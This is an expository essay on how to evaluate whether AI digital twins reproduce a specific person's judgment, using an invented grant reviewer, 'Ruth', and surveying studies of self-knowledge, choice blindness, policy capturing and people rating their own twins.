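# Who should judge whether an AI faithfully reproduces a specific person's judgment

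## What it means to copy a person's judgment, and who could check the copy

An AI copy of a person is a system that answers questions, writes messages or makes decisions as that specific person would. Builders usually start with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives, and add records of the person, such as interviews, survey answers, emails or past decisions. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, an engineering term for a computer model of a physical system. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) distinguish such copies, which they call personal agents and which replicate the user's voice and reasoning, from personalised agents, which are tools customised for a user. They imagine, for instance, a copy that replies to its owner's email. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference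 Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a "digital psychological twin" that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know whether it is faithful, but it is not obvious who can judge this. We use one invented example throughout. A research foundation relies on Ruth, an experienced grant reviewer who over ten years has recommended funding or rejection for several hundred proposals and written comments on each. The foundation builds a copy of her to assess new proposals. Ruth is the target, the person whose judgment the copy should reproduce.

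### Four things a copy can get right

Ruth's style is to write short comments that open with the weakest point, and to use "underpowered" where her colleagues write "small sample". Her biography includes training as an epidemiologist and running a large trial that failed. She has stated opinions, including that foundations should fund more replications and that big research consortia waste money. She also makes decisions in new cases, such as a replication study led by a big consortium, where those two opinions support opposite decisions.

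A copy can succeed at any of these and fail at the others. A good mimic could write Ruth's comments after reading twenty of them and still not know which proposals she would fund. A formula that weighs sample size, budget and topic might predict most of her verdicts without producing any prose. Her stated opinions are a better guide to her decisions than her style is, but they leave open how much weight she gives each consideration, where her threshold lies, and which of a proposal's fifty features she will notice. Personality is not listed separately because it shows through the other four. A cautious reviewer, for example, hedges in her comments, says that she dislikes risk, and turns down speculative work.

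Published schemes make similar distinctions. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for models that imitate individuals, divides fidelity into "mindset coherence", which covers opinions, memory and reasoning, and "linguistic expression", which covers vocabulary, tone and syntax. It has no separate category for decisions in new cases; the closest is logical reasoning. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on such decisions. Two people's twins hold a simulated first conversation, and each twin then rates how much it liked its partner. Because these steps are separate, a twin could talk like its owner but rate like someone else. Ye and colleagues point out that the usual checks, whether a twin sounds human or fills in questionnaires as its owner does, cannot show which step is at fault.

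### How builders make a copy

The simplest method is prompting. The builder leaves the language model unchanged and puts material about the target in the prompt, the text the model processes before it answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used the full transcript of a two-hour interview. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used each person's answers to about 500 survey questions, roughly 128,000 characters. For Ruth, the prompt might hold an interview, fifty old reviews, the new proposal and an instruction to assess it as she would. Where this material doesn't cover a point, the model relies on general knowledge, including what epidemiologists of her age tend to think, so the copy may reproduce a typical reviewer. The copy's degree of individuation is how much better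 it matches Ruth than it matches other reviewers.

Retrieval suits archives too large or too varied to put in a prompt whole. A program converts every passage in the archive into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each new question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one volunteer's private messages from about ten years and retrieved up to five items for each question. *CloneMem* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI copies, assumes a wider archive of diaries, social media posts, direct messages and emails. Such records are fragmentary and span years in which people change their minds. A search for Ruth's view of consortia might return an enthusiastic email from 2016 and miss the remark in which she took it back.

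Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder continues training it on the target's own writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the target's next word. Guo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common variant that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Ruth's emails only occasionally contain verdicts, so training on them would mostly teach the model her style. Training on proposals paired with her verdicts would aim to teach it her decisions.

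Builders also mix these methods. Wellyanto and colleagues combine prompting with retrieval, and Guo and colleagues add retrieval to a fine-tuned model. Ye and colleagues model judgment separately, with a small statistical model called an "appraisal head" that uses the twin's impressions of a conversation and the owner's past ratings to predict a rating.

### Three judges

In self-assessment, the target judges how faithful the copy is. Only Ruth has access to her private reasons. She may know that she turned down a proposal because its recruitment plan reminded her of her own failed trial, although she wrote only "feasibility doubtful". She can therefore notice if the copy rejects a similar proposal for reasons that would never have swayed her.

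Ruth's access to her own judgment has limits, though. *AI Expert Twin* (2026), a proposal for modelling how experts work, starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark about skilled practice that "we can know more than we can tell". Much of what guides an expert is intuitive and hard to put into words. An interview cannot pass on to the copy what Ruth is unable to articulate, and when she later assesses the copy, she may compare it with her own account of how she decides, which may be wrong. She also has a stake in the answer. A reviewer prone to what psychologists call self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself as better than the evidence warrants, might recognise herself most readily in a copy that is fairer than she is.

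In peer assessment, people who know the target or the target's work judge the copy. A colleague who has sat on panels with Ruth for years may have noticed that she grows harsher towards the end of a long day, or that she goes easy on first-time applicants. Colleagues have also watched other reviewers, so they can tell which of her habits are peculiar to her. But they don't know her unspoken reasons, and they know her only in the settings they share. Ruth's sister might know her far better than any colleague does but have no view on how she reads a budget.

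In a blind discrimination test, a judge sees unlabeled output from the target and from the copy and tries to tell them apart. The idea descends from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine had to pass for a human in written conversation, but here the machine has to pass for a particular person. When the judge must pick the genuine item from two or more, the test is called a forced choice, and pure guessing would be right half the time with two items and a quarter of the time with four.

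Blind judges do not know which text came from a machine, so a liking or distaste for machines cannot sway their choice, and the experimenter can mark every answer right or wrong. But they can use only what the test shows them. A stranger given two crisp paragraphs of criticism, one recommending funding and the other rejection, will choose based on the prose unless they know which way Ruth leans. If the test shows only the verdicts, and Ruth and the copy both rejected the proposal, the stranger cannot tell them apart.

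A test can be blind whoever the judges are. Ruth's colleagues can judge blind, and so can Ruth, if the foundation shows her old reviews that she no longer remembers. Guo and colleagues gave the same blind ranking task to acquaintances of their volunteer and to strangers who had only a short profile. The result of a blind test therefore means little unless the reader knows how well the judges knew the target.

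### Checking the judges against recorded choices

All three judges offer opinions about the copy, but Ruth's own record allows a direct check. The foundation sets aside 100 proposals she has already decided and removes her verdicts and comments on them from everything the builder uses: the prompt, the archive and the training data. The copy then decides the same 100, and someone counts the matches. Decisions withheld in this way are called held-out choices. Ye and colleagues apply the principle by withholding one conversation, building each twin only from the person's other conversations, and comparing the twin's rating with the one the person gave after the withheld conversation. The separation has to be thorough. If a rejected applicant resubmitted a proposal with small changes, and Ruth's comments on the second version stayed in the archive, the copy could look up an answer it should have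 had to predict.

Held-out choices can also test the judges. Suppose the foundation builds two copies, one matching 75 of Ruth's 100 verdicts and the other 60, and asks Ruth, her colleagues and a panel of blind readers which copy is more like her. A judge who prefers the copy with 60 matches is responding to something other than decisions, perhaps the prose. But the record covers only the kinds of proposal that have reached Ruth so far, and some of her verdicts would have come out differently on another day.

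That last weakness can be measured. Ruth decides the 100 proposals once in March and again in April, without looking at her earlier verdicts. If she gives the same answer on 80, her self-consistency ceiling is 80 per cent. It would be unreasonable to expect a copy to agree with her much more often than she agrees with herself. Normalised accuracy takes this into account:

normalised accuracy = the copy's agreement with the target ÷ the target's agreement with themselves

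If the copy matches 60 of Ruth's March verdicts, its raw accuracy is 60 per cent and its normalised accuracy is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Park and colleagues define the measure this way, with two weeks between the two rounds; Peng and colleagues call the same ratio relative accuracy. The time between rounds matters because after two days Ruth may remember what she wrote, and after two years she may have changed her mind for good reasons, which is not the same as being inconsistent.

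The ratio can make a copy look better than it is. Suppose Ruth rejected 75 of the 100 proposals in March. A program that rejects everything would match her 75 times and earn a normalised accuracy of 0.94, well above the copy's 0.75, although all it captures about her is that she is strict. Readers therefore need to see the raw agreement, the retest figure and the score of a trivial rule together. Park and colleagues' revised paper reports raw accuracy alongside the retest figure in its main text for clarity.

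A copy can also score above the ceiling. Suppose Ruth has a settled leaning on each proposal and on any given day follows it with probability *p*. Her March and April verdicts agree if she follows her leaning both times or departs from it both times, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.80, which gives *p* ≈ 0.89. A copy that always returned her leaning would match about 89 of her March verdicts, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11. This is possible because day-to-day noise affects both rounds of the retest but only one side of the comparison with a steady copy. Psychologists express the same fact in terms of correlation. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so answers that correlate at 0.64 between two rounds could in principle correlate at up to 0.80 with a perfect predictor. Under these assumptions,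 a copy that matched 95 of Ruth's verdicts would suggest luck or leaked answers.

### Accuracy and endorsement

Suppose the record shows that Ruth marks down applicants from universities she has not heard of. An accurate copy will do the same. Ruth may be appalled when she sees this and disown the copy, and she might much prefer a version without the habit, even though it would match her past verdicts less well. A copy is accurate if it decides as she would have, even if she is unwilling to stand behind those decisions and so does not endorse it. Counting matches therefore cannot settle whether she endorses a copy, and her approval is at best indirect evidence that it is accurate.

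Medical ethicists have had to separate what a person would choose from whether others should follow that choice, because doctors regularly treat patients who cannot speak for themselves. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a relative or other surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the "counterfactual question" of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to follow the answer. Better prediction helps only with the counterfactual question.

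Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, add that a patient makes a decision by signing an advance directive, a set of written instructions, whereas even a highly accurate prediction is only evidence about a decision. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for whom a directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". Likewise, a correct forecast that Ruth would reject a proposal is not a rejection by her, so the foundation needs her authority as well as an accurate copy to send out a rejection in her name. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting a person's autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but their case for the digital psychological twin concerns patients who left no usable instructions, where the alternative is a relative's guess.

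Neither question has a direct answer for such patients. There may be no record of what they wanted, they cannot confirm a prediction, and the illness may have changed those who recover. Earp and colleagues propose to test the method on people who can still decide, by asking them what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with the predictions. This test against held-out choices shows how well the method works across people, but it cannot establish that the copy of a particular patient is accurate when that patient can no longer be asked.

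Even when the person being copied can be asked, their answer may depend on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with preferences that shift as people use AI systems, defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they look back on it with their later preferences. Ruth might approve the copy's verdicts when she first reads them, then reject a third of them two years later, after seeing which projects succeeded.

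## Experiments on how well people recognise and predict themselves

To judge whether a copy resembles her, Ruth has to know what she is like. Psychologists were studying how well people know themselves long before AI copies existed, and they often found self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. This is hard to prove, because when a man calls himself an above-average teacher, few measures of teaching are good enough to show that he is wrong. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, explains in University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off* that this is why he and Erin Whitchurch studied faces. A photograph records what a person looked like on a given day, so they could compare it with what the person believed they looked like.

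### Recognising one's own face

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), Epley and Whitchurch photographed volunteers and used software to morph each portrait towards a very attractive face and, separately, towards an unattractive one, each in steps of 10 per cent up to 50 per cent. With the original photograph, this gave eleven images of each volunteer. The volunteers returned some weeks later and tried to pick the original from among the eleven. On average, they chose a version more attractive than the original.

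People may choose enhanced pictures of themselves out of vanity, or because blending smooths the skin and evens out the features, which could make anyone's picture look more natural to them. To test this, Epley and Whitchurch repeated the task with other people's faces. The volunteers also chose flattering versions of a friend's face, but not of a near stranger's. In one of the studies, which used a research assistant's face, the volunteers did not enhance it at all. The software treated every face alike, so it cannot explain the difference between friends and strangers.

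In a further experiment, volunteers searched for their own face among other faces and found it faster when the researchers had made it more attractive. The bias was also larger in people who scored high on indirect tests of self-worth, but it was not linked to what people said about their self-worth on questionnaires. Epley and Whitchurch concluded that the bias is largely automatic. If so, asking Ruth to be honest about her copy will not remove it. The result for friends suggests that peer assessment could be biased too, since a colleague who is fond of Ruth might also prefer a flattering copy.

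Wen and Kawabata (2014) compared how well people recognise their own faces with how well their peers recognise them. They photographed ten students at Keio University in Tokyo who took a weekly class together, and enlarged or shrank the eyes in each picture by 5, 15 or 20 per cent. The students saw four versions of a picture at a time and chose the one most like the real face. They chose the unaltered picture about 55 per cent of the time for classmates and 35 per cent of the time for themselves. They chose their own face with slightly enlarged eyes almost as often, at 32 per cent. They also took longer over their own face, 12.1 seconds on average against 8.5 for a classmate's, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

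Two months later, the same ten students did the task with altered mouths. They chose the unaltered picture 43 per cent of the time for classmates and 25 per cent for themselves, and they favoured a picture of themselves with a slightly smaller mouth. Students from other universities, who didn't know them, rated larger eyes and smaller mouths as more attractive, so both errors were flattering.

The original sample was only ten people, and the gap in accuracy did not reappear when Wen and Kawabata tested 22 other students, who chose unaltered pictures equally often for themselves and for others. The researchers had photographed each student only about 25 minutes earlier, which may have helped the students recognise themselves. The students also knew one another less well than the original ten did, which may have made it harder to recognise others. They still preferred slightly enlarged eyes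 in their own faces. Wen and Kawabata suggest that people might show the same bias towards people they are strongly attached to. That would explain why their participants judged classmates' faces accurately while Epley and Whitchurch's participants chose flattering pictures of their friends.

People can also misjudge their own likeness without flattering themselves. *Not looking yourself* examined the photographs people choose for identity documents. David White, one of the researchers, told the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2015) that strangers who had seen a person's face for less than a minute judged likeness more reliably than that person did. He thinks people's memories of their own face interfere with how they see its current appearance. Ruth could make a similar mistake if she compares the copy with a mixture of how she reviewed in 2016 and how she reviews now.

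Maister, De Beukelaer and colleagues (2021), in *The Self in the Mind's Eye*, object to experiments that show people their real face or a mild distortion of it, because seeing the pictures may correct the mental image the experiment is meant to measure. They added random visual noise to an average face to make pairs of slightly different faces. Each of 77 students saw 500 pairs and chose the face in each that looked more like their own. The average of the chosen faces served as the student's self-portrait. The portraits resembled the students faintly. Other people, choosing between two options, matched face and portrait correctly 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

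The portraits also reflected what the students believed about their own personalities. Strangers' ratings of the personality each portrait suggested correlated with the student's self-description, even after the researchers controlled for the impression the student's real face gave. Students with higher social self-esteem produced more accurate portraits, which does not fit the simple idea that self-regard distorts self-perception.

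Circumstances also affect which faces people recognise as their own. Zell and Balcetis, in *The Influence of Social Comparison on Visual Representation of One's Face*, asked participants to find their face among morphs. Comparing themselves with other people affected which one they chose, even though they could use a mirror. Cazzato, Ellis and Makris (2024), in *'Magic cosmetic fillers'*, blended the faces of 30 young women with those of strangers who had had cosmetic fillers. Whether a woman accepted a blend as herself depended partly on whether she saw it for half a second or two seconds.

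Ruth may know her own judgment better than her face, because she sees her face only in mirrors and pictures but experiences her reasoning as it happens. But a judgment is harder to check than a face, which leaves more room for flattering beliefs. The experiments on faces show that people can err even about something they see every day. To learn how far Ruth would err about her reviewing, we need experiments on what people do.

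### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and the psychologist David Dunning asked students how they and their peers would act in situations that called for generosity or cooperation. They then put students in those situations and recorded what happened. The figures are in Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013) and Cornell University's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001).

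| Situation | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving part of a $5 fee to charity | about half | about $1.80 | $1.53 |

In every case the students were much too optimistic about themselves and much more accurate about others. The donation figures come from only thirteen donors, calculated from Cornell University's reported total of $19.89 at $1.53 each, but the larger errors were all in the same direction.

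In another of the experiments, students could do a hard task themselves or pass it to someone else, who was either another student or a ten-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would do the hard task, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier one, and they were as willing to give the hard task to the girl as to a student.

These averages show that people overrate their own virtue, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone can predict a particular person. Suppose the foundation's reviewers recommend 30 per cent of proposals. A colleague who knows this could predict Ruth's overall rate quite well without knowing anything about her, and a copy built on that knowledge would have no individuation. The foundation needs a judge who can tell which proposals Ruth would fund, or how she differs from other reviewers.

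Dunning describes a study in which 90 per cent of the eligible students in a large class said they would vote in a coming presidential election. Other students, given five pieces of information about each of these students, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted a turnout of 67 per cent. The actual turnout was 61 per cent. Dunning also compares how well the two groups' predictions separated voters from non-voters, using a correlation, which is 1 if the predictions match behaviour perfectly and 0 if they are no help. The students' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.51, and the other students' predictions at 0.48.

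The self-predictions were therefore slightly better at telling people apart, but much worse at predicting the overall rate. Surprisingly, a lifetime of knowing themselves gave the students little advantage over predictions based on five facts. People who know someone well may do better than that, a question for the research on who knows a person's traits best. Voting is also a single, familiar act, whereas Ruth's hundreds of verdicts depend on details that five facts could not convey, so her advantage over a stranger may be larger.

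Dunning thinks people understand how circumstances affect others' behaviour but believe they are exempt themselves. In an experiment he ran with Emily Balcetis, students predicted whether they would help a researcher who spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at roughly 90 per cent, whether they were alone or in a group of three. For other people, they predicted a drop from 72 per cent alone to 50 per cent in a group. In the real situation, helping fell from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. The students had predicted the size of the drop for others fairly well, at 22 percentage points compared with the actual 27, but had overestimated how often both they and others would help. The Psychologist also describes companion experiments on the effects of a good or bad mood and of the chance to cheat anonymously.

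Ruth could make the same mistake about her reviewing. If her verdicts grow harsher late in the day, an accurate copy might reproduce the pattern. She might then reject the copy as unlike her because she wrongly believes she applies one standard all day, rather than because she refuses to endorse the pattern.

### When people do not overrate themselves

Most of these predictions were about being good, where people have a reason to think well of themselves. Ruth's belief that she treats unknown universities fairly is also about being good. Epley and Dunning's results give less reason to expect a flattering error in her belief that she cares more about sample size than about novelty, because that belief isn't obviously about being good.

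Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, studied how accurately people predict their own behaviour when sharing out a reward, donating money and avoiding rudeness. People from individualist cultures overestimated how well they would behave, while people from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on duties to the group, were generally more accurate. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour about equally well. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

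Other psychologists doubt that collectivist cultures are free of the bias. In *Pancultural Self-Enhancement* (2003), Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi found that Americans rated themselves above their peers on individualist traits such as independence, while Japanese participants did so on collectivist traits such as loyalty. On this view, people everywhere overrate themselves on the traits their culture values. This finding is partly compatible with the earlier one, because it concerns how people rate their traits, while the earlier one concerns how well they predict a specific act. Someone may think themselves unusually loyal and still correctly predict how many sweets they will give away. But a foundation with reviewers from several countries could not correct all their self-assessments by the same amount.

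People also underrate themselves. Moore and Small (2007) found that people tend to rank themselves above others when a task is easy and below them when it is hard. They attribute this to people knowing more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Suppose nearly everyone gets nine questions out of ten right on an easy test. A woman who knows that she got nine may guess that others got seven and conclude that she is above average. On a hard test, where nearly everyone gets two right, she may guess that others got four and conclude that she is below average. Moore and Small found that these errors grow when people have accurate information about their own performance and shrink when they have accurate information about other people's.

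This explanation fits comparisons with other people, such as a driver's belief that he is better than most. It does not account for the students who said they would buy a daffodil and then did not, because they misjudged only their own behaviour. Knowing one's record does not always help either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a 2024 study of tournament chess players that used official ratings as an objective measure of ability. The players knew their ratings and what they meant but were still overconfident, especially the weaker players.

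Ruth could therefore err in either direction. If she thinks she is weak on statistics, she might decide that a copy is too clever to be like her when its comments on statistics are only as good as hers.

### Defending choices one did not make

People who assess a copy usually give reasons, which make their assessment more persuasive. Research on choice blindness suggests that these reasons deserve less weight than they seem to. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these trials he used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

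Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included suspicions voiced afterwards. The others explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none. When the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed the switch.

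Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. They gave 160 people a paper survey with twelve statements, some about general principles and some about current controversies, and asked how far they agreed with each. One statement held that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to glue on the back of the survey, exposing the reversed statements. Their ratings didn't change, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers, including the two reversed ones.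 Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Suppose the foundation shows Ruth a rejection that the copy wrote, labels it as her own work, and asks her to explain it. She might explain it fluently and sincerely even if she would have funded the proposal. Her explanation would be evidence of how well she can make sense of a rejection, but only weak evidence that she would have rejected the proposal herself.

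Choice blindness does not show that Ruth would miss a bad copy if she were looking for one. The participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and some may have kept quiet out of politeness. Someone who knows a machine wrote the review, and whose job is to find its mistakes, is more alert. The experiments also tested single answers that people had given moments earlier with little thought. Ruth has developed her view of big consortia over ten years, so she would probably notice if the copy began to praise them. The risk of missing an error is greatest in borderline cases, where she could have decided either way and a copy is also most likely to be wrong.

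### Comparing an expert's reasons with their ratings

Because experts make many similar judgments, researchers can work out what drives their decisions without asking them. This is called policy capturing, and an expert's policy is the weight they give to each feature of a case.

Ruth would begin by rating 100 proposals from 0 to 100. The researcher scores each proposal on features that might matter to her, say sample size, value for money, the applicant's record and novelty. It helps to put these scores on a common scale, so that 0 is the average proposal and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) better. A regression then finds the weights that bring the following formula as close as possible to all 100 of her ratings:

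rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × sample size + *b*₂ × value + *b*₃ × record + *b*₄ × novelty

Suppose it gives *b*₀ = 52 and weights of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The weights add up to 20, so sample size carries 60 per cent of the total weight, value 20, record 15 and novelty 5. The researcher asks Ruth to divide 100 points among the four features according to how much each influences her, and she answers 30, 30, 20 and 20.

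The difference affects decisions. A proposal that is one unit above average on sample size, one unit below on value, and average otherwise scores 52 + 12 − 4 = 60 with the fitted weights. Ruth's stated percentages, applied to the same total of 20, give weights of 6, 6, 4 and 4 and a score of 52 + 6 − 6 = 52. If she funds anything above 55, she would fund this proposal according to the weights fitted to her ratings but reject it according to her own account. A builder who wrote her account into the prompt would have given the copy the wrong policy.

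Mismatches of this kind are common. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in 1971 and found that judges overestimate the weight they place on minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Experts thus tend to believe that their judgment is more complex than a formula needs to be to describe it.

A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the expert lacks self-knowledge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers try to recover the same policy twice, from the ratings and from the expert's description, and that either attempt can fail. If large studies at Ruth's foundation nearly always come from experienced applicants, the regression cannot show which of the two features she responds to. If she rejects every proposal below some minimum sample size and ignores size above it, a formula that adds up weights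 will misdescribe her, though her own account may be right. She might also misunderstand the question, taking "influence" to mean how much novelty ought to matter in science, or how often she thinks about it, rather than how much it changes her ratings.

### Recognising one's own policy

In two studies, *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research* (1989) and *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty tested whether students could recognise their own judgment policies. They fitted a policy to each student's ratings and found the usual poor match with the weights the student reported. They also showed each student a set of fitted policies that included the student's own and asked them to find it. In the earlier study 7 of 11 students succeeded, and in the later one 35 of 77 did. The sets were large enough that guessing would rarely have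 worked.

This is the best experimental support for self-assessment. It suggests that people know more about their own judgment than they can put into words, much as someone may recognise a street they could not draw. Judging a copy also relies on recognition, since Ruth can see that a verdict is unlike her without stating her weights. If that is right, experts' failure to describe their policies is a stronger argument against using interviews to build a copy than against letting the expert judge the result.

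More than half of the students in the larger study failed to find their own policy, and how much the successes show depends on the alternatives they were offered. If Ruth's policy is the only one in the set that puts sample size first, she can find it just by knowing her top priority. A harder test would offer her weights of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent alongside 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, which put the features in the same order but lead to different decisions in close cases. A copy built by a competent team will probably get her main priorities right, so she would need to detect these smaller errors.

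The evidence on experts at work is less encouraging than the evidence on students. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that included their colleagues' policies. Some policies came from a statistical analysis of the doctors' decisions and others from the doctors' own statements. The doctors recognised their stated policies no better than the calculated ones. If the statements had reflected firm self-knowledge, the doctors would probably have recognised them more easily.

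In a second experiment, researchers recorded which information each of 30 doctors chose to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not of what affected their decisions. Doctors may therefore know what they attend to without knowing how much weight they give it. Ruth, who reads every budget line by line, could believe that budgets matter a lot to her even if they hardly ever change her verdict. She would then recognise herself in a copy that discusses budgets at length, whatever it decided.

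The students in Reilly and Doherty's studies also saw only weights, without prose that could sway them. The foundation could imitate this by building copies of Ruth and of five other reviewers, having all six assess the same new proposals, and showing her only the verdicts, without names or comments. She would pick her own copy one time in six by guessing, and several rounds with different proposals would show whether she does better. If she does, she can recognise something of her own judgment in the decisions themselves. When she rates a single copy she knows is hers, with comments in her own style, nobody can tell whether she is responding to its decisions, its prose or its label.

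## Studies in which people rate AI copies of themselves

### Watching one's own twin

Some builders nevertheless validate their systems by asking people to rate copies they know to be their own. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CogniPair*, did so with a platform where digital twins go on simulated speed dates and job interviews. Participants first played a text adventure in which they chose, for example, whether to walk towards mountains, a forest, a town or a beach. A language model used their choices in 12 to 15 such scenes to estimate their scores on five broad personality traits, and each person's twin was based on those scores.

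Twenty people then watched recordings of their twins on dates, and ten others watched theirs answer interview questions. They rated the fidelity of the twins' behaviour on a seven-point scale, with an average of 5.6 for dates and 5.8 for interviews. They agreed with the twins' choices 74 per cent of the time on dates and 81 per cent in interviews.

The fidelity ratings are well above 4, the neutral point of the scale, but a pleasant, fluent twin that knew nothing about the person watching might also have scored above 4. Ye and colleagues report no ratings of such a generic twin or of a twin built for somebody else. The second comparison would be especially useful because people readily accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect), and a twin based on five trait scores could easily benefit from this. If participants rated their own twins 5.6 and strangers' twins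 presented as their own 5.3, only 0.3 points would reflect what the twins captured about them in particular. A model can "match a population while missing the person", as Wellyanto and colleagues put it, and people who see only their own twin cannot tell when this happens.

The agreement figures also need a chance baseline. After a simulated date, a twin says yes or no to meeting the other person. If a participant and a twin each independently said yes to 85 per cent of partners, they would agree about 74 per cent of the time by chance, with both saying yes about 72 per cent of the time and both saying no about 2 per cent. In the paper's two worked examples, a date and a job interview, the twins on both sides say yes, so it would be worth checking whether twins say yes to nearly everyone.

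The order of answers also matters, and Ye and colleagues do not report asking participants to choose before they saw the twin's choice. Someone unsure about a second date can easily go along with a choice the twin has already made and explained, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. The 74 per cent may therefore show how often people found the twin's choice acceptable, and an acceptable choice is easier to make than a correct prediction of what the person would have chosen.

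### Answering before seeing the twin's answer

In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), Chan, Di and colleagues built AI twins of 88 crowd workers, who are paid to fill in online surveys. Each worker answered 25 questions about their background and three surveys on social and political issues. From these answers, the twin predicted the worker's replies to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The workers answered those 43 questions themselves before seeing any of the twin's replies.

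The twins missed by 1.22 points on average. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares twins with their human counterparts across 19 studies, calculates accuracy by dividing the error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. With a range of 6, an error of 1.22 gives an accuracy of 0.80. For comparison, a program that always chose the middle of the scale would score 0.71 if the workers' answers were spread evenly over the seven points, and more if they clustered near the middle. The twins were also given the workers' age, education and political views, so some of their accuracy may come from predicting what people of that background tend to think.

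Sixty-one per cent of the workers said that the twin's answers often matched their own, and another 32 per cent said that they sometimes did. But the workers saw predictions for only about half the questions, because the system displayed a prediction only when the language model gave it a probability above 75 per cent. The displayed predictions missed by 0.97 points on average. The two averages imply that the hidden predictions missed by about 1.5 points, so the workers based their impression on the twin's more accurate answers. Ruth's impression would be skewed in the same way if the builder showed her only the reviews the copy was most confident about.

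### Profiles inferred from messages at work

The most detailed study of people judging their own copies concerns style rather than decisions. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Marshall, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) studied 20 employees of one large organisation. ASPECT is a system that infers how someone communicates from what they have said and written. Each employee exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. A language model searched these for examples of 23 traits, such as talkativeness, humour and angriness, and used the examples to fill in a 92-item questionnaire about how the employee communicates at work, scoring each item from 1 to 5. The employees had already answered the same questionnaire about themselves before they saw ASPECT's scores, so the study had 1,840 pairs of ratings.

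The two ratings were identical in 23.8 per cent of pairs, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, and differed by 1.39 points on average. If the employees' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 3 would miss by only 1.2 points on average. ASPECT did better at ranking each employee's traits from strongest to weakest. The correlation with the employee's own ranking averaged 0.39 across single items and 0.72 across the questionnaire's six broad dimensions.

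Even the figure of 0.72 is weak evidence that ASPECT captured what distinguishes one employee from another. Most employees probably describe themselves as more precise than aggressive, so a typical employee's profile would rank the traits roughly correctly for nearly everyone. A better test is whether ASPECT identified which employees had more of a trait than their colleagues. Its correlation with the self-ratings was 0.48 for expressiveness, 0.39 for verbal aggressiveness, 0.18 for preciseness and about zero for manipulating other people's impressions. For the narrower traits, it was often near zero. With 20 people, all these correlations are imprecise.

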